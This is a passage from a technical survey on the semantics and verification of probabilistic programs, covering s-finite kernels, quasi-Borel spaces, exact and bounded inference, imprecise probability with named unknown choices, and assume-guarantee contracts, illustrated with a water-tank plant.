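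Because scores can exceed 1, a program's total weight can also exceed 1 and can even be infinite. A kernel in this wider sense gives each set of outputs a weight between 0 and infinity for each input. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) sets out the definition of s-finite kernels that Sam Staton introduced for program semantics. A kernel is finite if a single finite number bounds its total weight for all inputs, and s-finite if it is a sum of countably many finite kernels. In *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels*, Vákár and Ong (2018) endorse Staton's argument that s-finite kernels correspond exactly to first-order probabilistic programs, which cannot use functions as values.

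The restriction to s-finite kernels ensures that the order of independent steps doesn't matter. Suppose one step draws x uniformly between 0 and 1, and another picks y using a measure that gives weight 1 to every single point. If we draw x first, exactly one y matches it, so the runs with x = y have total weight 1. If we pick y first, the chance that x equals it is zero, so the same runs have total weight 0. This can happen because the second step isn't s-finite. As *Compositional Active Inference I* (2021) explains, the Fubini-Tonelli theorem guarantees that s-finite steps give the same result in either order. *The Geometry of Bayesian Programming* (2019) notes that this lets a compiler reorder sampling and scoring. String diagrams need the same property, because boxes drawn side by side have no order.

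### Random functions

Sometimes the unknown part of a model is a whole function. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how the outflow from a tank depends on the depth of the liquid may want a distribution over possible functions. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler example. Its program draws a slope and an intercept from normal distributions, builds a linear function from them, conditions on five noisy data points, and returns the function itself.

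The usual foundations of probability can't interpret such programs in general. We first choose which sets have probabilities, and a function is measurable if the inputs it sends into any of the chosen sets also form a chosen set. Robert Aumann proved that no choice of sets of measurable functions from real numbers to real numbers makes the operation that applies a function to a number measurable. If both the outflow law and the depth are random, an event such as "the outflow exceeds 1" may therefore have no probability.

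Heunen and colleagues avoid this by choosing the random variables first. A quasi-Borel space is a set X with a collection of permitted functions from the real numbers to X. We can think of the real number as a random seed and of each permitted function as a way to turn the seed into an element of X. The collection must satisfy three conditions:

- Every constant function is permitted.
- Applying a measurable function to the seed before a permitted function gives another permitted function.
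- If we split the real numbers into countably many Borel sets (sets built from intervals) and use a permitted function on each, the combined function is permitted.

A probability distribution on X is then a permitted function together with a distribution for the seed. A random outflow law is permitted when the outflow is a measurable function of the seed and the depth together. If the law is "outflow equals k times depth" and k depends on the seed, k only has to be a measurable function of the seed. Expected values reduce to ordinary integrals over the seed. For standard Borel spaces, such as the real line, the new theory has the same functions as the old one.

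Research on these foundations continues. *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2026) describes a 2026 type theory by Ahman and colleagues that is based on quasi-Borel spaces and can express conditional expectation within the language.

### Observing an exact value

Scoring by a density is not always enough to define what an exact observation means. Suppose the levels of two tanks are independent and uniform between 0 and 3 metres, and somebody reports that they are equal. Exact equality has probability zero, so we might allow a small tolerance and shrink it towards zero. If the tolerance applies to the difference h1 - h2, the mean level approaches 1.5 metres. If it applies to the ratio h1/h2, the mean approaches 2 metres, because a ratio within 0.001 of 1 allows a gap of 3 millimetres at a level of 3 metres but only 1 millimetre at 1 metre. The modeller therefore has to specify whether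 the instrument compared the levels by difference, ratio or some other quantity.

*Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) shows that existing techniques based on scoring or shrinking tolerances can both disagree with sound statistical reasoning. Saad instead defines conditioning through disintegration and derives an explicit Bayes' rule for programs with loops, branches and mixtures of discrete and continuous variables. Common inference algorithms can use this formula directly.

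### Why inference is expensive

Inference means computing the probabilities a program defines. Holtzen and colleagues prove that exact inference for Dice is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg point out that this holds even for programs without random choices, because the difficulty comes from functions that call other functions. Without function definitions, inference is still NP-hard.

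A short program can even have an answer that is too long to write down:

```
f0() := flip(0.5)
f1() := f0() and f0()
f2() := f1() and f1()
...
```

Each function returns true only if two independent calls to the previous one return true, so the probability that fₙ returns true is 1/2^(2ⁿ). For f₃₀, the exact probability has more than a billion binary digits. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg therefore ask only for the first d digits.

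Dice translates a program into logical formulas. For the disease program, let a1 and b1 be the two flips in the first call to `test`, and a2 and b2 those in the second. The patient passes the observation when this formula is true:

```
(x and a1 and not a2)  or  (not x and b1 and not b2)
```

Dice adds up the probabilities of all the ways to make the formula "the observation holds" true, which gives 0.0196. It does the same for "x and the observation holds", which gives 0.00000099, and divides the second number by the first to get the probability of x given the observation. To avoid listing every case, Dice stores formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions that share repeated parts. Once the graph is built, the calculation takes time proportional to the graph's size.

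This works well on some large models. Munin, a Bayesian network with about 800,000 parameters, has more than 10¹⁶²² paths when written as a program. Dice compressed it into a graph of about 11,000 nodes and found the distribution of one variable in 1.9 seconds. But Dice took 67 minutes to compute the distributions of all Munin's variables, while Ace, a specialised solver for Bayesian networks, took 3.5 seconds.

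Dice compiles each function once, but every call needs fresh variables for its flips. In a chain of calls, the number of variables grows steadily. In the doubling example, it reaches 2ⁿ, or about a billion for f30, before Dice computes any probabilities.

### The treewidth algorithm

Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg compute the meaning of each function separately and then reuse it. For f30, this means squaring a number 30 times. For the disease program, it means computing the 2 × 2 matrix of `test` once and using it for both calls.

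A single function can still contain too many variables for a direct calculation, since a part with p inputs and q outputs needs a matrix with 2^(p+q) entries. The algorithm keeps the parts narrow with these steps:

1. Group the boxes of the function's diagram into nested clusters, so that few wires cross the edge of any cluster.
2. Turn the clusters into small functions that call one another, each with at most two lines.
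3. Write each small function as an algebraic expression that uses sequential and parallel composition.
4. Substitute these expressions into one another to get an expression for the whole diagram.

A computer then evaluates the expression from the inside out. It multiplies matrices for sequential composition and takes their Kronecker product (every entry of one times every entry of the other) for parallel composition.

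How narrow the parts can be depends on the function's primal graph. This graph has a vertex for each variable and an edge between any two variables that occur together in a line, in the list of inputs, or in the list of outputs. Its treewidth measures how far it is from being a tree. A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1, a ring has 2, and a graph with an edge between every two of its n vertices has n - 1. The graph for `test` has treewidth 2. Finding the best clusters is itself NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a known approximation whose clusters are at most about twice as wide as the best ones.

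The running time is polynomial if all functions have bounded treewidth and the inverse of the acceptance probability is at most exponential in the size of the program. The second condition is needed because the last step divides by the acceptance probability, which magnifies rounding errors. For the disease program, the inverse is about 51, so the calculation needs about six extra binary digits. A program that observed f30 would need about a billion extra binary digits.

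Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg say that no existing inference algorithm has this guarantee, but they leave open whether their method is faster in practice. Dice can also exploit structure that treewidth ignores, for example when one variable affects another only if a third is false.

### Loops and exact answers

Dice allows only loops with a fixed number of passes. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, use a puzzle by Elchanan Mossel to show what unbounded loops add. Someone throws a die until it shows a 6, and every throw turns out to be even. How many throws should we expect? As a program, the puzzle is:

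```
throws := 0;  die := 0
while die is not 6:
    die := a random number from 1 to 6
    observe(die is even)
    throws := throws + 1
```

On each pass, the loop ends with a 6 with probability 1/6, continues with probability 1/3, and fails the observation with probability 1/2. A successful run with n throws has probability (1/3)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/6. Summing over all n gives an acceptance probability of 1/4, and the expected number of throws in a successful run is 1.5. Many people answer 3, which would be right for a die with only the faces 2, 4 and 6. With an ordinary die, every extra throw is another chance to get an odd number, so long runs are less likely to pass.

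Exact inference needs a finite representation of the infinitely many possible numbers of throws. *Probabilistic Programming Meets Automata Theory* (2025) uses weighted automata, which are networks of states with a weight on each transition. The puzzle needs only one state, with a transition of weight 1/3 back to itself and an exit of weight 1/6. The approach currently covers discrete programs, and extending it to certain continuous distributions is future work.

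### Bounds that a checker can verify

A bound is often enough for a safety specification. After three passes of the die program, accepted runs have a total probability of 0.241 and unfinished runs have 0.037, so the acceptance probability lies between 0.241 and 0.278. After ten passes, the gap between the bounds is less than 0.00002. Zaiser and colleagues prove that such bounds always contain the true value and converge to it if the program terminates with probability 1.

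Counting unfinished runs cannot give an upper bound on the expected number of throws, because those runs might continue for any number of further throws. Zaiser and colleagues' second method looks for an upper bound that shrinks by a constant factor with each further throw. Their tool, Diabolo, uses it to show that the expected number of throws exceeds 1.5 by at most 0.0000008. It found bounds of this type for 37 of 43 benchmark programs, usually in well under three seconds. The bounds aren't always tight. For a random walk in three dimensions, they show only that the expected value is between 9.4 and 685,000. Diabolo also can't handle continuous distributions.

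An upper bound for a loop can come with a simple certificate. Suppose somebody proposes that the acceptance probability of the die program is at most c. One pass succeeds immediately with probability 1/6 and returns to the start with probability 1/3, so it is enough to check that

```
1/6 + c/3 ≤ c
```

The value 0.3 passes, since the left side is 0.267. The smallest value that passes is 0.25, so 0.2 fails. The check needs only one iteration of the loop, even though the loop can run forever. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025) uses the same kind of check to bound the probability that a hospital program releases a patient who is still sick. The program treats and tests the patient until the disease seems unlikely enough.

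Most inference tools compute probabilities for the end of a run, but "the tank never overflows" concerns every moment. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability that such a property holds, given observations that can also extend over time. Its prototype, TPInfer, uses stochastic barrier certificates, which play the same role for random systems as the box did for the tanks.

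For a small example, suppose the water in a tank starts 1 metre below the rim. Each minute it rises by 10 centimetres with probability 1/3 and falls by 10 centimetres with probability 2/3, until the tank is either full or empty. Give a level n steps below the rim the value 2⁻ⁿ. The expected value after one step is

```
1/3 × 2^-(n-1)  +  2/3 × 2^-(n+1)  =  2^-n
```

The value therefore never increases on average. It is 1 at the rim and never negative, so the probability of reaching the rim is at most the starting value, 2⁻¹⁰, or just under 0.001.

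### What sampling can show

The simplest way to estimate a posterior is to run the program many times and discard the runs that fail an observation. A million runs of `hasDisease` would leave about 19,600, and on average one of those would have a sick patient. More than a third of such million-run batches would leave no runs with a sick patient, so the estimate would be zero.

More sophisticated samplers waste fewer runs. Metropolis-Hastings repeatedly proposes a change to the current run and accepts or rejects it, so each outcome eventually appears with the right frequency. Sequential Monte Carlo moves a population of partial runs forward together and favours those that fit the observations. *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (2025) improves both by splitting a program into factors, so a change in one place doesn't require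 recalculating everything. Most of its 16 test programs have loops with no fixed limit on the number of iterations.

Samplers of this kind are correct in the limit, but as Zaiser and colleagues point out, they usually give no strong guarantee about the error after a finite time. They can also be wrong without any visible sign. Zaiser and colleagues report that Pyro, a widely used tool, gave wrong results for a program with a loop. The algorithm relied on an undocumented assumption that every run makes the same number of random choices. The samples fell outside guaranteed bounds, which exposed the mistake.

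If a program contains no observations, independent runs of it can support a statistical claim. If about 3,000 simulated storms produce no overflow, we can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of one is below 0.001. That may be good enough for many engineering decisions, but it isn't a proof, because a plant that overflows more often would sometimes pass the same test. A strict safety certificate can rest on exact inference or sound bounds. Sampling is still useful for finding candidate certificates and quickly showing that a proposed bound is false.

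### Proofs about the tools

Anyone who relies on an exact probability from a tool has to trust the tool, so the probability alone is not a certificate. Holtzen and colleagues prove that Dice's translation of programs into formulas preserves the meaning of every program, but the proof covers the translation rules, not the OCaml code that implements them.

Other projects have a proof assistant check the argument. Zaiser and colleagues describe Zar, a compiler that its developers verified in Coq. It turns discrete programs with loops and observations into samplers, and the proof shows that the samplers are correct. The proof doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, so the sick patients would be just as rare. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (2026) deals with the continuous case.

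*Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) lists machine-checked work on the underlying mathematics in three proof assistants. Isabelle has an extensive library of quasi-Borel spaces. In Rocq (formerly Coq), researchers have used s-finite kernels to formalise programs with continuous sampling and conditioning. Lean has an automatic prover for measurability, which is tedious to prove by hand. The paper itself is about differential privacy, which limits how much a randomised program reveals about any one person. Its Isabelle proofs include a composition result that lets an engineer bound the privacy loss of a whole program from the losses of its steps.

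A program logic is a set of rules for deriving facts about a program from its text. *Formal verification of higher-order probabilistic programs* (2018) bases such a logic on quasi-Borel spaces, so it covers programs that use functions as values. *Bayesian Separation Logic* has rules for scoring. *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* (2026) uses quasi-Borel spaces to prove an inference method correct. Part of the proof shows that the weight the method computes for each run is a density of the program's distribution. An auditor would have to trust the people who wrote such a proof and the code unless a proof assistant checked both.

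For the water tanks, a program also has to assign a probability to every inflow. The original specification covers any inflow between 0 and 1, including a full inflow that never stops. A program that draws a new inflow uniformly every minute makes a long full inflow extremely unlikely. If the lower tank's walls were only 3.9 metres high, such a program would estimate the risk of overflow as close to zero, although a steady full inflow would cause one. *noDice* (2026) presents a prototype for discrete programs that can also make choices without probabilities, which is a step towards removing this limitation.

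## Can one language hold both probability and unquantified uncertainty?

An engineer usually knows the frequency of some events in a plant but only a range for others. Records might show that the pump is faulty on 1 per cent of days, while a newly installed alarm has a false alarm rate somewhere between 0.05 and 0.10. The probability of a fault after an alarm is then also a range, from 0.088 to 0.161. Uncertainty that nobody can express as a single probability is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. A modeller could assume a false alarm rate of 0.075, but a certificate would then depend on a number that nobody has measured. Ammann's 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* therefore asks, among other things, for a framework that "hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty".

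The usual way to describe such a mixture is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, any of which might be right. Convex means the set contains every weighted average of its members. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, illustrate it with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Every distribution in the credal set gives red a probability of 1/3, while green can have anything from 0 to 2/3. Most people would rather bet on red. No single distribution makes red the best bet against both other colours, because green and blue would each need a probability below 1/3, but their probabilities must add up to 2/3.

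### One coin and one unknown choice

Suppose a plant has two separate tanks and somebody shuts the drain of one, but we don't know which. A fair coin determines which tank a storm fills. The plant overflows if the storm fills the tank whose drain is shut.

If the person picks which drain to shut before the storm, the chance of an overflow is exactly 1/2, however they pick. If they can watch the storm first, the chance can be anything from 0, if they always shut the drain of the tank that isn't filling, to 1, if they always shut the drain of the tank that is.

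A program for this has one line for the unknown choice and one for the coin. Neither line mentions the other, so a compiler would normally be free to reorder them. But if the coin comes first, does the choice depend on it? The language has to specify this, and a rule about order isn't enough. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, start from two ordinary laws. The first lets a programmer swap independent lines and delete unused ones. The second lets a line that begins both branches of an `if` move in front of it. Their example has three outcomes, but the same steps work for the tanks, with `choose` for the unknown choice and "true" for an overflow:

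```
x := choose;  z := flip(0.5)
if z then x else not x

    = swap the lines, then move the choice into both branches

z := flip(0.5)
if z then (x := choose; x) else (x := choose; not x)

    = rename the second x, then move both choices to the front

x := choose;  y := choose;  z := flip(0.5)
if z then x else not y
```

The program at the top overflows with probability 1/2. The program at the bottom always overflows if x is true and y is false, and never overflows if x is false and y is true. A language that keeps both laws must treat these programs as equal, so it can't distinguish a probability of exactly 1/2 from a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1.

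Algebra gives an even worse result. Write s & t for an unknown choice between s and t, and s + t for a fair flip between them. Suppose that the order of the alternatives never matters, that choosing between two copies of the same thing changes nothing, and that choices and flips can trade places. Then

```
s & t  =  (s & t) + (s & t)
       =  (s & t) + (t & s)
       =  (s + t) & (t + s)
       =  (s + t) & (s + t)
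       =  s + t
```

and the unknown choice has become a fair coin.

### Sets of distributions as a monad

Language designers often describe effects such as randomness with a monad. A monad turns plain results into results with an effect and has a rule for flattening two layers of the effect into one. In the powerset monad, a result is a set of possibilities, and a set of sets flattens to its union. In the distribution monad, a distribution over distributions flattens to the weighted average of those distributions.

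A set of distributions is the obvious way to represent probability and unquantified uncertainty together. Flattening two layers of these into one requires a way to turn a distribution over sets into a set of distributions. A distributive law does this while respecting the flattening rules for both sets and distributions, as well as any relabelling of the results. *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws* (Zwart and Marsden, 2020) recounts an argument, credited to Gordon Plotkin, showing that no such law exists.

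The argument needs only four outcomes. A coin flip picks the set {a, b} or {c, d}, and an unknown choice then picks an outcome from that set. Suppose a distributive law turns this two-step process into a set S of distributions.

1. Relabel d as a, and c as b. Both sets become {a, b}, so the coin no longer matters and the result must be "certainly a, or certainly b". Every distribution in S therefore lies entirely on {a, d} or entirely on {b, c}.
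2. Relabel c as a, and d as b. By the same reasoning, every distribution in S lies entirely on {a, c} or entirely on {b, d}. Combined with step 1, this makes every distribution in S certain of a single outcome.
3. Relabel b as a, and d as c. Now the choice no longer matters and the result must be a fair flip between a and c. Every distribution in S therefore gives {a, b} a probability of exactly 1/2, which contradicts step 2.

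Zwart and Marsden add that Dahlqvist and Neves later proved a stronger result, that no flattening rule makes sets of distributions into a monad.

Requiring every set to be convex, meaning that it contains all averages of its members, avoids the contradiction. The natural S contains four fair flips: a or c, a or d, b or c, and b or d. The relabelling in step 1 turns two of these into a fair flip between a and b, which the set "certainly a, or certainly b" lacks. With convex sets, both sides contain that flip, and they agree.

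Convex sets of distributions form a monad, which much of the earlier work on programming languages uses. But this monad lets an unknown choice depend on earlier coin flips. In the tank example, the result is 1/2 if the choice comes first and anything from 0 to 1 if the coin comes first, so programmers can no longer swap independent lines. According to Liell-Cock and Staton, the noDice prototype has the same problem because it doesn't name its unknown choices.

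### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton propose giving every unknown choice a name, so that two choices with the same name always turn out the same way. The derivation for the tanks then stops halfway, because both branches contain `choose(a)` and renaming the variable x to y doesn't change the name a. The last program needs two names, a and b, and a modeller would write it deliberately if the person can watch the storm.

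A program's meaning is now a table with one distribution for each way the named choices can turn out. For the tanks, the chance of an overflow is:

| a | b | drain shut before the storm | drain shut after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| true | false | 1/2 | 1 |
| false | true | 1/2 | 0 |
| false | false | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Taking every weighted average of the rows gives the credal set. The names act as an extra input wire whose value nobody knows, so programs compose by the same matrix multiplication as Markov kernels. The result is a graded Markov category, where each arrow has a grade that records its unknown choices. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) uses this structure to translate a simpler language with flips and unknown choices into string diagrams, so that modellers can prove facts about programs by rewriting diagrams.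 The calculation that turned an unknown choice into a coin fails here at its second line, because swapping the two sides of a named choice also requires exchanging "true" and "false" for that name.

### What the names cost

Names make the language distinguish programs that have the same credal set. On their own, `choose(a)` and `not choose(a)` can each have any chance of being true from 0 to 1. But replacing one with the other in the second branch of the tank program changes the chance of an overflow from exactly 1/2 to anything from 0 to 1, so the language has to distinguish them. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that adding any further equation to their theory would either equate programs with different credal sets or break the laws of composition.

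Modelling somebody who reacts to information requires a separate name for each thing they might see. An operator who watches ten on-off sensors could see 1,024 readings, so the model would need 1,024 names.

A fixed but unknown frequency is also awkward to express, because each unknown choice happens only once. Suppose a valve sticks with the same unknown probability p on each of two days. The chance that it sticks on exactly one of them is 2p(1 - p), which ranges from 0 to 1/2. Using one named choice for both days gives 0, because the valve then sticks on both days or neither. Using a separate named choice for each day gives a range of 0 to 1. A modeller can approximate p by using named choices to select it from a list such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, but this makes the program longer.

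The theory covers only finitely many outcomes and has no loops that could allow an unlimited number of unknown choices. It therefore cannot yet handle the original tank specification, in which the inflow can take any value between 0 and 1 at every moment.

### From theory to software

The 2026 paper by Liell-Cock and Staton, which ARIA helped to fund, implements named choices in IMP, a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. If two steps in a row use the same name, Haskell's type checker rejects the program before it runs. To use a submodel twice with separate unknowns, the programmer tags each copy, which adds a prefix to every name in that copy.

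IMP compiles programs to binary decision diagrams, as Dice does. It represents each coin flip as a variable with a fixed weight and each unknown choice as a variable with an unspecified weight. To find exact bounds, it computes the probability for every combination of true and false values of the unknown choices and takes the smallest and largest results. If the program contains an observation, IMP normalises each combination separately and discards any that make the observation impossible. In the alarm example, the two combinations correspond to the lowest and highest false alarm rates.

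Twenty unknown choices give more than a million combinations. No known method avoids this kind of growth in general, because computing exact bounds is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

### Whether bounds widen

Bounds on parts sometimes combine without losing precision. In one of IMP's examples, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying the bounds gives a probability between 0.36 and 0.81 of reaching the goal, and both ends are possible because each move has its own unknown.

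The left tank overflows if the storm fills it and its drain is shut. The chance of this is between 0 and 1/2, and the same is true of the right tank. Each range is as narrow as possible, but adding them gives a range of 0 to 1 for an overflow at the plant, when the true chance is exactly 1/2. The sum is too wide because the separate ranges don't record that only one drain is shut.

Liell-Cock and Staton prove in general that composing the named programs and then computing the credal set never gives a larger set than composing the credal sets of the parts. Composing bounds on the parts is therefore safe, but the result can be loose. Keeping the names until the end avoids the looseness caused by discarding information about shared choices.

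IMP's fastest method loses this advantage. It sends intervals through the decision diagram in a single pass and ignores the requirement that the weights for "true" and "false" add up to 1. By its rules, the tank program again gets a range of 0 to 1. In an example from Liell-Cock and Staton, the method puts an expected score between -5 and 5 when it is exactly 0. A safety check can still use such a range, because it always contains the true range. The check might reject a safe plant but would not approve an unsafe one. IMP can also search for the extremes by gradient descent, which is fast but can miss them. On urns with increasing numbers of colours, the search stayed accurate only up to nine colours.

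### Unknowns that unfold over time

Wang's theory of nondeterministic systems treats the unknowns as a separate system, whose states serve as the names. A map from this system to the plant describes how the plant behaves for each way the unknowns could turn out. If someone later supplies probabilities for the unknowns, composing them with the map gives an ordinary random trajectory.

Wang's construction brings Knightian uncertainty into the same framework as wiring and maps between systems. However, when two systems are connected, the joint distribution computed up to one o'clock may not match the one computed up to noon on events before noon. Wang notes that simple examples of this mismatch exist and leaves finding conditions that rule it out to future work. The construction is purely mathematical and has not yet been implemented in software.

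Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian programme starts from agents that learn and plan. Each of an infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses is a set of possible environments, and the agent judges a plan by its worst expected result. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements this kind of planning for finite problems. Unlike the members of a credal set, each member of its sets has a numerical offset as well as a probabilistic part.

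The compositional part of the programme is less developed. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* proposes a language for building hypotheses in which "or" merges two sets and adds all weighted averages of their members, while "and" takes their intersection. A first-order version works on finite sets. The full version, which also allows statements about statements, has no working semantics yet, partly because intersections can change abruptly. For example, "the level is exactly 2 + 1/n metres" contradicts "the level is exactly 2 - 1/n metres" for every n, but both approach "the level is exactly 2 metres" as n grows, so the contradiction disappears in the limit. Restricting the plant to finitely many states doesn't help, because there are still infinitely many possible beliefs about them.

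*Infra-Bayesian Logic* also has an example in which the bounds widen at every step. A machine should switch between two states at each step, but it may fail to, with an unknown probability. If this probability is at most 10 per cent, the chance that the machine is in the wrong state after ten steps can be anything from 0 to 65 per cent. This range is exact if the failure rate can depend on the machine's current state, since the worst case is a machine that fails only when it is in the correct state. If the rate is the same at every step and in both states, the chance is at most 45 per cent.

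## How do contracts combine guarantees about parts?

A supplier who promises that a tank won't overflow usually means under certain conditions. An assume-guarantee contract states both the guarantee and the assumptions about the component's surroundings on which it depends. Engineers can then bound the behaviour of a plant using only the contracts of its parts. This helps when a supplier delivers compiled code without revealing the equations, as with a Functional Mock-up Unit (FMU).

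### Assumptions and guarantees as sets

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines contracts with ordinary set theory. As in Willems's approach, a component is the set of behaviours (histories) it allows, and connecting two components keeps the behaviours that both allow. A property is a set of acceptable behaviours.

A contract is a pair of properties (A, G), the assumption and the guarantee. An environment of the contract is any component whose behaviours all lie in A. An implementation is any component that produces only behaviours in G when connected to an environment of the contract. The two tanks of the cascade, which start empty, could have these contracts:

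```
              assumption A             guarantee G
upper tank    u ≤ 1 at all times       q ≤ 1 at all times
lower tank    q ≤ 1 at all times       h2 ≤ 4 at all times
```

The flow q between the tanks is 0.5 h1, so q ≤ 1 exactly when h1 ≤ 2. A pump that never delivers more than 0.8 is an environment of the upper tank's contract.

A contract doesn't restrict what an implementation does when the assumption fails. Replacing the guarantee "q ≤ 1" with "q ≤ 1, or u exceeds 1 at some time" therefore doesn't change which components implement the contract. A contract is saturated if its guarantee G includes every behaviour outside its assumption A, as the second version does. A component implements a saturated contract exactly when all its behaviours lie in G. All contracts below are saturated, though the examples leave out the extra clause.

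One contract refines another if it accepts every environment the other accepts and allows only implementations the other allows. In symbols, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) when A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′. For example, a replacement tank that drains at 0.3 times its level keeps h2 at or below 4 for flows up to 1.2. Its contract, "if q ≤ 1.2 then h2 ≤ 4", refines the lower tank's contract, so an engineer can install it without rechecking the rest of the plant.

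Engineers can also combine several contracts for the same component. Suppose the lower tank has a second contract, "if q ≤ 0.5 then h2 ≤ 2". The conjunction of the two is (A ∪ A′, G ∩ G′), which provides each guarantee whenever its own assumption holds. Merging instead requires the environment to meet both assumptions, and then provides both guarantees. It suits a tank with one contract about its level and another about its temperature.

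### The contract of the whole

For two connected components, the composite contract is

```
G = G1 ∩ G2
A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ (everything outside G)
```

The combined guarantee allows only the behaviours that both components allow. The combined assumption must be weaker than A1 ∩ A2, because A1 ∩ A2 would require the cascade's environment to keep q below 1, which the upper tank is supposed to guarantee.

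Incer and colleagues derive the assumption from a principle of Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport. An environment of the whole, together with any implementation of one part, must be an environment for the other part. Let E be the set of behaviours that the environment allows. The least restrictive implementation of the first contract is G1 itself, and likewise for the second, so the principle requires

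```
E ∩ G1 ⊆ A2        E ∩ G2 ⊆ A1
```

A behaviour in E that lies in both G1 and G2 must therefore lie in both A1 and A2. Any other behaviour in E lies outside G, which gives the formula for A. Conversely, every environment that satisfies the formula meets both conditions, because saturation means that A1 contains every behaviour outside G1 and A2 contains every behaviour outside G2. The environment doesn't have to prevent behaviours outside G, since the components already rule them out.

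In the cascade, every behaviour with u ≤ 1 belongs to A. It either satisfies the upper tank's guarantee, in which case q ≤ 1 and both assumptions hold, or it lies outside G. The plant as a whole therefore needs only the assumption u ≤ 1. The upper tank then guarantees h1 ≤ 2, and the lower tank guarantees h2 ≤ 4. The composite refines the original specification, which allowed up to 4.5 metres.

The box gave the same numbers, but the contracts remain useful when a component changes. For instance, an upper tank whose outflow follows the square root of the depth still satisfies its contract. Its level rises only while the inflow exceeds the outflow, so the outflow can't pass 1. The lower tank's bound therefore still holds without recalculation, even though h1 may settle at a different level.

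The algebra also has an operation called the quotient, which finds the contract a missing part must satisfy. Applied to the plant's specification and the upper tank's contract, it requires the lower tank to satisfy "if q ≤ 1 then h2 ≤ 4.5". Any tank that drains at 0.223 times its level or faster meets this requirement, but the outlet narrowed by scale to 0.2 drains too slowly.

### Bounds that depend on each other

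With the two-way pipe, each tank's contract assumes the other tank's guarantee:

```
tank 1:   if u ≤ 1 and h2 ≤ 4,  then h1 ≤ 6
tank 2:   if h1 ≤ 6,            then h2 ≤ 4
```

Both contracts are correct, but the composition formula isn't enough to derive the two bounds from u ≤ 1. In a behaviour with u ≤ 1 where h1 reaches 7 and h2 reaches 5, neither tank's assumption holds, so both saturated guarantees hold. The behaviour is therefore in G but outside A1 ∩ A2, and the composed contract relies on the environment to prevent it.

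To rule this behaviour out, we need to know how the levels change over time. Both tanks start empty. If both bounds have held up to some time T, the differential equations give

```
h1(T) ≤ 6 (1 - e^(-T/2))        h2(T) ≤ 4 (1 - e^(-3T/4))
```

Both levels are strictly below their bounds at T. Water levels can't jump, so the bounds also hold for a short time after T. This means there is no first moment when either bound fails, so the circular argument is sound.

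*Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) distinguishes two ways to satisfy a contract. A component satisfies it weakly if the guarantee holds for as long as the assumption has held, and strongly if the guarantee also holds for a little longer. Weak satisfaction is enough to combine guarantees in a cascade, but a feedback loop requires strong satisfaction. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) extends both results to systems that can jump as well as change smoothly. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) divides time into windows of equal length and proves that guarantees met in one window also hold in the next.

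An artificial example shows why weak satisfaction isn't enough. Two vessels start empty, and each fills at a rate equal to the square root of the other's level. Each weakly satisfies the contract "if the other vessel stays empty, this one does too", because it has no inflow while the other is empty. Both vessels staying empty is one solution of the equations, but h1 = h2 = t²/4 is another, in which both levels reach 1 metre after two minutes.

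This can happen because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. Dynamics are locally Lipschitz if their steepness is bounded near every state. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns that circular reasoning can fail without this condition. *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) proves that a component strongly satisfies its contract if its dynamics are locally Lipschitz, its safe set is closed, and it stays safe under small disturbances to the dynamics. Both levels can stand still at the bounds of 6 and 4 metres, so even a small disturbance could push them past those bounds. With bounds of 6.5 and 4.4 metres, a level at either bound falls by at least 5 centimetres per minute, so a small enough disturbance cannot push it higher.

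For systems that change in steps, Dardik and Kang (2025) automate the search for such bounds in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. Their method looks for an inductive invariant of each component, a condition that holds at the start and that no step of the component can break. Together, these conditions form an invariant of the whole system. In two case studies, they found evidence that this is faster than searching for one global invariant.

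### Promises about what eventually happens

If a safety property such as "h2 never exceeds 4" fails, it fails at a definite moment, which is why the argument could rely on there being a first failure. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, and no finite history can violate it.

Suppose a pipe has two valves, both shut, and each valve's controller opens it once the other is open. Both controllers satisfy the contract "if the other valve eventually opens, this one eventually opens", yet both valves stay shut forever. It would be circular to conclude from the two contracts that the valves open, because each contract assumes what the other is meant to guarantee.

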